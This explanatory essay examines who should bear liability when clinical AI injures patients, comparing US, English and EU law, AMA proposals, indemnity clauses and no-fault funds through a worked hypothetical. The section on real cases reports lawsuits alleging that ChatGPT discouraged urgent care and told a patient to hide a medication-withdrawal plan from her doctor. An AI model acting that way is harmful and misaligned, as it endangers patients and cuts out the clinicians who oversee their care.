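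Doctors who expect juries to blame them may practise defensively even if real juries turn out to be lenient. Some will have seen headlines such as *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Fear of overriding the AI could then add to automation bias, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial followed many wrong recommendations even without any legal threat. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors who use AI products as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*).

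### From questionnaires to verdicts

These experiments are better at showing what changes people's judgments than at predicting verdicts. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of the case, so the AI's correct alert very probably did cause more of them to blame the radiologist. When she had overridden a correct alert about a brain bleed, similar shares of participants sided with the patient in two successive studies (72.9 and 74.7 per cent). But these figures don't mean that a real radiologist in her position has a 75 per cent chance of losing.

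Real jurors hear far more than the participants in these experiments, who read about a page and were told as a fact that the radiologist had missed something. In a trial, each side calls medical experts, who might disagree about whether the bleed was visible at all, and a lawyer can question the radiologist about her reasons. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing, and courts can't choose jurors that way.

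The radiology studies also gave participants only the radiologist to blame. They could say whether she had met her duty, but not whether the hospital had bought poor software or the developer had designed alerts that were easy to ignore. The prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' survey had more parties to choose from, and blamed the developer more than the clinician. Jurors in a case like Sampson's, with a developer, a clinic and two doctors in court, might also spread the blame.

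Discussion among jurors could make the effect larger. Suppose 12 people with the views of Bernstein's participants vote before they start talking. The chance that at least seven side with the patient is about 94 per cent if each has a 74.7 per cent chance of doing so, and about 47 per cent if each has a 52.9 per cent chance. If the early majority then usually persuades the rest, a second reading of the scan would roughly halve the patient's chance of winning. This calculation ignores the evidence, the rules on how many jurors must agree and how persuasive each juror is, but it suggests that a modest difference in a survey could matter a good deal in court.

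Such findings may matter even more outside court. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle, and Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* study, expects hospitals to use such findings when they decide whether to settle. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. A lawyer who believes that jurors punish radiologists for overriding AI will advise paying more, so the belief will affect what patients receive even if no jury has confirmed it.

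### The record of real cases

Few court decisions exist to compare with the experiments. In Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), Neel Guha and Michelle Mello reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. Fewer than 51 involved AI, because the count includes ordinary software. The claims fell broadly into three kinds: faults in software that manages care or resources, doctors' use of software to make decisions, and failures of software in medical devices.

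Guha and Mello describe obstacles that help explain why there are so few cases. Patients can normally sue a manufacturer over a faulty product under product liability law, but courts have hesitated to apply that law to software because it is not a physical object. Federal law blocks some state claims over devices that the FDA has cleared. In most states the patient must also show that the developer could have used a safer design, which is hard to do without seeing how the system works. A patient who sues the doctor instead must show that it was unreasonable to follow the software or to depart from it. These rules make it more practical to sue the doctor, even when the patient's main complaint is about the software.

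Real negligence cases over medical AI were still scarce in September 2026, and Tacconelli and colleagues gave this as a reason for using invented ones. But patients and families have begun to sue AI companies directly. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

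In November the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported on a lawsuit by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. The parents say that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for coming off her epilepsy medicine, and that it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI said its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

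These are allegations, and the reports describe no ruling in either case. Neither case involves a professional who was supposed to check what the AI said, so OpenAI cannot cite a doctor's final authority over the patient's care, as HeartWise did. It may cite the patients' own choices. The engineer's parents can answer that argument if they can prove that the chatbot told her to keep information from her doctor, because her doctor was the person most likely to have stopped her.

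## Competing proposals for dividing liability

When a doctor uses an AI and a patient is harmed, the patient usually has to sue the doctor or the hospital. In most US states they remain liable for what happens while they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing "a standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of doctors, wants to move much of that liability to developers and hospitals. Others would leave it with the doctor, or pay patients from a fund regardless of who was at fault.

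### A missing blood test

One of the AMA's worries is an AI that gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to check. Suppose a 58-year-old woman with heart failure sees a doctor at a hospital that requires its doctors to use an AI prescribing tool. A blood test that morning at an outside laboratory showed dangerously high potassium. The hospital's link to the laboratory delivers results a day late, and the tool treats a missing result as if nobody had ordered the test. It relies on a normal result from the week before and recommends spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium further.

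The doctor sees the recommendation and the words "laboratory results checked". She can't see which results the software used, and the new one is not yet in the record. She prescribes the drug, and two days later the woman's heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but she can't work for a year, and her losses come to $300,000.

The developer wrote software that ignored missing results, and the hospital installed it without fixing a slow link. The doctor did what most careful colleagues would probably have done.

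### What the AMA proposes

The AMA set out its general view in an issue brief on 29 October 2026, following earlier guidance on how organisations should govern clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The brief gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct duties to prevent harm. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patients when so much of the AI's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

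The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a fault in an AI prescribing tool injures one patient in every 20,000 recommendations, causing an average of $15 of harm per recommendation.

| Who acts | What they do | Cost per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Phones the laboratory every time | $12 |
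| Hospital | Repairs its link for $100,000 | $2 in the first year, over 50,000 recommendations |
| Developer | Makes the software show missing results for $400,000 | 40 cents in the first year, over 1 million recommendations |

If phoning prevented half the injuries, the doctor would spend $12 to prevent $7.50 of harm. She would also be slow to learn that anything was wrong, because if she used the tool 2,000 times a year, she would see such an injury about once in ten years. The developer's customers together would see about 50 such injuries a year.

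The figures are invented, but a developer will often have this advantage because one repair reaches every customer. The advantage is smaller when the doctor can check the missing fact in person. The clinician treating the boy with seizures could have weighed him in a minute, which no developer could have done.

In November the AMA adopted a more specific policy, which Bettelheim (2026) describes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. It calls for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. A hospital, insurer or technology vendor that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors the product caused.

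The AMA has wanted something like this for years. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that putting all the liability for an algorithm's output on its user "seems misguided". In its response to the White House's AI plan, the AMA also argues that worry about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. This is a fair point if the AI is good, because patients lose out when their doctors avoid it.

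### What a shield would add

The woman's doctor already has a good defence, because even a competent doctor can't act on a result that nobody has shown her. A liability shield would mainly save her the cost and strain of a lawsuit. That has some value, especially since mock jurors judged radiologists differently depending on what an AI had found.

A law that protected doctors who used the AI tool as intended would make a bigger difference to a careless doctor. Suppose the patient had mentioned that the laboratory phoned her about her potassium, and the doctor had prescribed the drug anyway. The doctor might well have used the tool as intended, but she would have ignored an obvious warning. If the law protected her, the patient would lose a good claim.

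The shield's protection therefore depends largely on what "as intended" means, and the developer writes the instructions. If the developer tells doctors to verify every input before prescribing, the shield will protect almost nobody, because hardly any doctor will do so. But the shield could cover a doctor who doesn't listen to her patient if the instructions only require her to read the recommendation.

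Lawmakers could avoid both results by protecting a doctor from liability only for errors she could not reasonably have detected with the information and time she had. Negligence law already provides nearly the same protection, so the main gain would be certainty, and perhaps an earlier end to weak cases.

The AMA's position also contains a tension. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March asked it to draft model laws declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. If a doctor's judgment is indispensable, she should normally answer for how she uses it. The two demands are compatible only if the shield is limited to errors her judgment could not have caught.

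### Replies from hospitals, manufacturers and patients

Hospitals and device makers have given their views in a related debate over whether the FDA needs a new framework for AI-enabled medical devices. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. This is consistent with the AMA's position on developers but doesn't address its point about hospitals that make a product compulsory. Although the woman's hospital could not inspect the model, it could have tested its own link by following a few results from the laboratory to the doctor's screen.

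AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. It is reasonable to require less monitoring of software that tidies up a doctor's letters than of software that recommends heart drugs. But a company that monitors very little will have few records of its software's errors, and an injured patient may need those records in court.

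A patient may care more about being compensated than about which insurer pays. If the law shields the doctor, the patient loses a defendant who normally has malpractice insurance and may have only a software company left to sue. The patient would then face the obstacles to suing over software that Guha and Mello describe. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, says patients may also find it hard to prove that the AI caused the harm. He adds that the companies and the hospital may blame each other.

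The AMA's demands for insurance and disclosure deal with part of this problem, so a legislature that passed the shield without them would probably leave patients worse off. Some patients might still gain from the shield, because many states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, and those caps may not apply to a claim against a software company.

### Keeping the professional answerable

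The best argument for leaving liability with the professional is that someone has to combine the software's advice with what only a person in the room can find out. A doctor who expects to defend her decision has a reason to ask further questions, which she might stop doing if the law let her rely on the software whenever she followed the instructions. Leaving liability with her also gives the patient an identifiable person to hold to account.

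The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would take this argument further than current law does. It would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional uses their AI, provided the developers publish certain details of how the model works and its limits. This is almost the reverse of the AMA's shield. The bill's premise is that an informed professional can judge when to trust the product, but the woman's doctor would not learn from a general document about a model's limits that this morning's blood test was missing.

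English law also starts with the professional's conduct. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that issues guidance on how existing law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the ordinary test of clinical negligence still applies. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

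Reasonable care will depend on the profession, the task and the situation. A clinician who doesn't understand her AI tool, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. A radiologist who refuses to use a system that is good at finding tumours may risk one too. The American standard of care may also come to include the use of AI, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). A doctor could then face a claim for following an AI, overriding it or not using it.

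Clyde & Co, a law firm, advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a record could help an injured patient as well as the clinician, but it would take time to write and might become formulaic.

Liability of this kind does little in the woman's case. Her doctor probably wasn't negligent, and so would owe her nothing. If a court did find the doctor negligent, the doctor's insurer would pay, but the software would go on ignoring missing results in every other hospital that uses it.

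### Making the institution pay

The hospital chose the tool, made it compulsory, connected it to the laboratory and decided how long each appointment would last. It treats many more patients than any one doctor, so it can notice a pattern of injuries and spread the cost of compensation. It is also likely to outlast a software company, just as the schools that used FEV Tutor outlasted that tutoring company.

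English law partly follows this approach. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a group of hospitals, owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which means it can give a task to someone else but remains liable if they do it carelessly. Clyde & Co says that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that an AI tool was defective. The trust is also liable when its employees use AI negligently.

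In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could owe her a non-delegable duty, partly because children, like patients, depend on the institution that has them in its care. A school that buys AI tutoring for use during lessons might owe its pupils a similar duty.

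However, the duty in *Woodland* covers a contractor's negligence, and an AI can't be negligent, because the law does not treat it as a person. A patient would still have to prove that the people who built, chose or installed the software were careless. Clyde & Co says the hardest case is one where the clinician reasonably relied on the AI and the AI was wrong. The defendant will argue that nobody breached a duty, and the claim may fail. The woman would have a better chance, because the trust would have discovered the delay if it had tested the link.

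In the United States, a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but many hospital doctors are not employees. Some states also hold a hospital directly liable for its own carelessness, for example with equipment. This gives the woman a reasonable claim, because her complaint is about a connection that only the hospital's staff could test.

Gerke and colleagues (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the FDA does not currently regulate AI transcription tools as medical devices. Clinicians may therefore be using software that nobody has independently tested. If one of these tools leaves a drug allergy out of the notes, a prescribing system that later reads those notes will miss it too.

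A rule that the institution always pays could lead a village clinic to give up a useful tool, because the clinic can't employ people to test software, as a large hospital can, and couldn't afford to pay for one bad injury. The institution would also need a way to recover money from the developer, who would otherwise have little financial reason to fix the fault beyond the risk of losing customers.

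Institutional liability does much less for pupils who learn something false. American courts have generally refused to judge whether a school taught well. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man who had graduated from high school reading at a fifth-grade level lost because the court found no workable standard of care for teaching. If an AI tutor taught a child a false rule about fractions, the child would very probably get no compensation. Liability matters more when a school ignores an alert about a suicidal pupil.

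### Treating software as a defective product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Applying this rule to AI would give the developer a direct reason to repair its software, and the developer could include the cost of injuries in the price. The woman would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that any particular engineer was careless.

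Guha and Mello found that American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are already concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. There are too few court decisions in medicine to be confident of that, and in the best-known case the Alabama court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer.

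Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but pure software does not clearly fit its definition of a product. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act might cover an X-ray machine with AI built into it but not a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser, although a patient could suffer the same injury from either. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition and was expected to consult the public on changes by the end of 2026.

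Strict liability for AI also raises the problem of what counts as a defect. A tool that is wrong about one patient in a thousand may be as safe as anyone can make it, and a developer that had to pay for every wrong answer might withdraw it even though it prevented more harm than it caused. The woman's case is easier because a program that reports "laboratory results checked" while a result is still pending has a fault that its designers could have avoided.

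### What the new European rules require

The European Union has gone furthest in treating software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products, so a patient injured next year by software that a hospital bought in 2025 may not benefit from the new rules.

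The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

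Courts must consider how a product can be expected to work with other products connected to it. That helps the woman, because a developer of prescribing software should expect some laboratories to send results late. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the hospital or the doctor made a mistake too. It can sometimes escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence would not work for a missing blood test.

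The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems and lets authorities fine companies that break them, but it does not itself compensate anyone. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

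The developer may have fallen short of Article 14, because a doctor can't interpret a recommendation properly if the screen hides that a result is missing. The hospital may have fallen short of Article 26, because it controlled the laboratory link. A breach could help the woman's claim for compensation, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered.

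These duties do not yet bind hospitals using AI that is part of a regulated medical device. Under the Act's original timetable, they would apply to such systems from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. For other high-risk systems, including software that evaluates what pupils have learned, the original date was August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

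The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue people who used AI carelessly, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A European patient suing the hospital instead of the developer therefore relies mainly on national negligence law.

### Contracts that change who pays

Even where the law makes a developer liable, its contract with the hospital can shift the cost to the hospital through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has indemnified the developer, the woman can win $300,000 from the developer, but the hospital must reimburse it. The developer then has little financial reason to spend $400,000 on a repair, even though the fault causes about $15 million of harm a year across all its customers.

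A cap on damages has a similar effect. Suppose the woman sues the hospital instead and wins, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which are $80,000. The hospital can recover at most $80,000 from the developer and bears the other $220,000 itself.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief targets these indemnity clauses. The strongest defence of the clauses is that two companies should be free to decide which of them insures a risk, and the hospital may get a lower price for accepting it. This defence works if the hospital knows how often the software fails; otherwise, it can't tell whether the discount is worth the risk. The AMA's demand for performance data therefore matters as much as its demand for protection from liability.

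Clyde & Co advises British hospitals to negotiate strong indemnities from developers, though most vendors would want the opposite. Without an indemnity, a hospital may still be able to recover a contribution under a 1978 statute. The firm also warns of "silent AI" in insurance, policies that neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from decisions made with AI. A patient could win her case and then have to wait while insurers argue over who should pay.

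Disclaimers aimed at patients are harder to justify than contracts between companies, because the patient did not choose the software and signed nothing with its developer. The new European directive bars developers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, and American legislatures could adopt the same rule.

### Paying without proof of fault

A compensation fund avoids most of these arguments. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. Its scheme covers many injuries from medical treatment and replaces up to 80 per cent of lost earnings. In the United States, a federal programme compensates people for certain vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

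A compensation fund may suit AI because some harms could leave a patient with nobody to blame. It could pay the patient within months, without putting her or the doctor through a trial. It could also spend less on administration. A 2006 study of American malpractice claims by Studdert, Mello and colleagues found that for every dollar of compensation, 54 cents went on administrative costs, including lawyers, experts and courts.

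Someone would still have to decide which injuries the fund covers. The woman already had heart failure, which can stop the heart on its own. If she had to prove that the AI's recommendation caused her injury, she would face part of the problem that the fund was meant to remove. New Zealand's scheme avoids much of this difficulty because it covers treatment injuries whether or not software was involved.

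A fund can also weaken developers' incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose two developers sell equal numbers of recommendations, and one causes $15 of harm per recommendation while the other causes $1.50. A flat levy of $8.25 per recommendation would pay for all the injuries, but the careful company would subsidise the careless one. The fund could charge each developer according to its record, as insurers do, although a new company would have no record and rare injuries would take years to show up.

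Some families want an explanation more than a payment. To give them one, a fund that pays without establishing what went wrong would need a separate investigation, and the investigators would need access to the software's logs.

### Liability that depends on the AI's role

A proposal in *Nature* in July 2026 would assign accountability according to how large a role the AI had, so that people with more control would bear more responsibility. A clinical officer in Nairobi who writes her own notes and receives a warning from an AI would keep most of the responsibility. If an AI in Utah renewed prescriptions on its own, most of the responsibility would fall on the people who built and deployed the system. This would guard against moral crumple zones, in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

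The AI's role is hard to measure. The woman's doctor signed the prescription, so on paper the AI only advised. But if the hospital's doctors change one recommendation in 200, the AI is in practice making most of the decisions. A rule based on formal approval would encourage companies to add a button for a doctor to click, which would reduce their liability without making anyone safer. A better rule would depend on what the doctor could see and how often doctors in her position changed the AI's recommendation. Hospitals could track how often this happens, though a low rate might also mean the AI was usually right.

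Knowing how large the AI's role was also wouldn't settle how to divide the non-medical share. The software ignored the missing result, which the hospital's link had delayed. A court would still have to ask which party should have prevented the injury, and that brings it back to the AMA's principle.

### Who would pay the woman

The schemes lead to different results for the same $300,000 injury. The table shows each result if her doctor was not careless and no contract shifts the cost.

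| Scheme | Who pays her | Who has reason to repair the fault | Is she compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law today | The hospital, if she proves it was careless | The hospital | Uncertain |
| English law today | The NHS trust, if its staff should have tested the link | The trust | Probably |
| AMA proposals | The developer, and the hospital for requiring the tool | Both | Probably, if the developer is insured and she can prove the fault |
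| Only the professional is liable | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| The institution always pays | The hospital | The hospital, and the developer if the hospital can recover its money | Yes |
| Product liability, as in the new EU directive | The developer | The developer | Probably |
| No-fault fund | The fund | The developer and the hospital, if the levy depends on their records | Yes, but perhaps not in full |
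| Liability by the AI's role | Mostly the developer and the hospital, if the rule looks past the doctor's signature | Both | Uncertain |

Placing all liability on the professional works worst here, because the woman gets no compensation and the software doesn't get fixed. It works better in the boy's case, where the clinician could have caught the error. That is a reason to hold the clinician liable only for what she could reasonably have seen.

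For the rest, the most promising arrangement may be to let the patient claim from the hospital and the hospital claim from the developer. The patient knows which hospital treated her, and the hospital has the contract, the logs and the lawyers to pursue a software company. This arrangement would work only if developers could not use indemnities and low liability caps to avoid their share, and small clinics would need insurance or a shared fund. Hospitals would probably resist it, since Anderson says they are already "deeply concerned" about using AI agents where the risks are high. But hospitals also decide whether to buy the software, and one that expects to pay for a missing blood test has good reason to ask the vendor what happens when a test is late.
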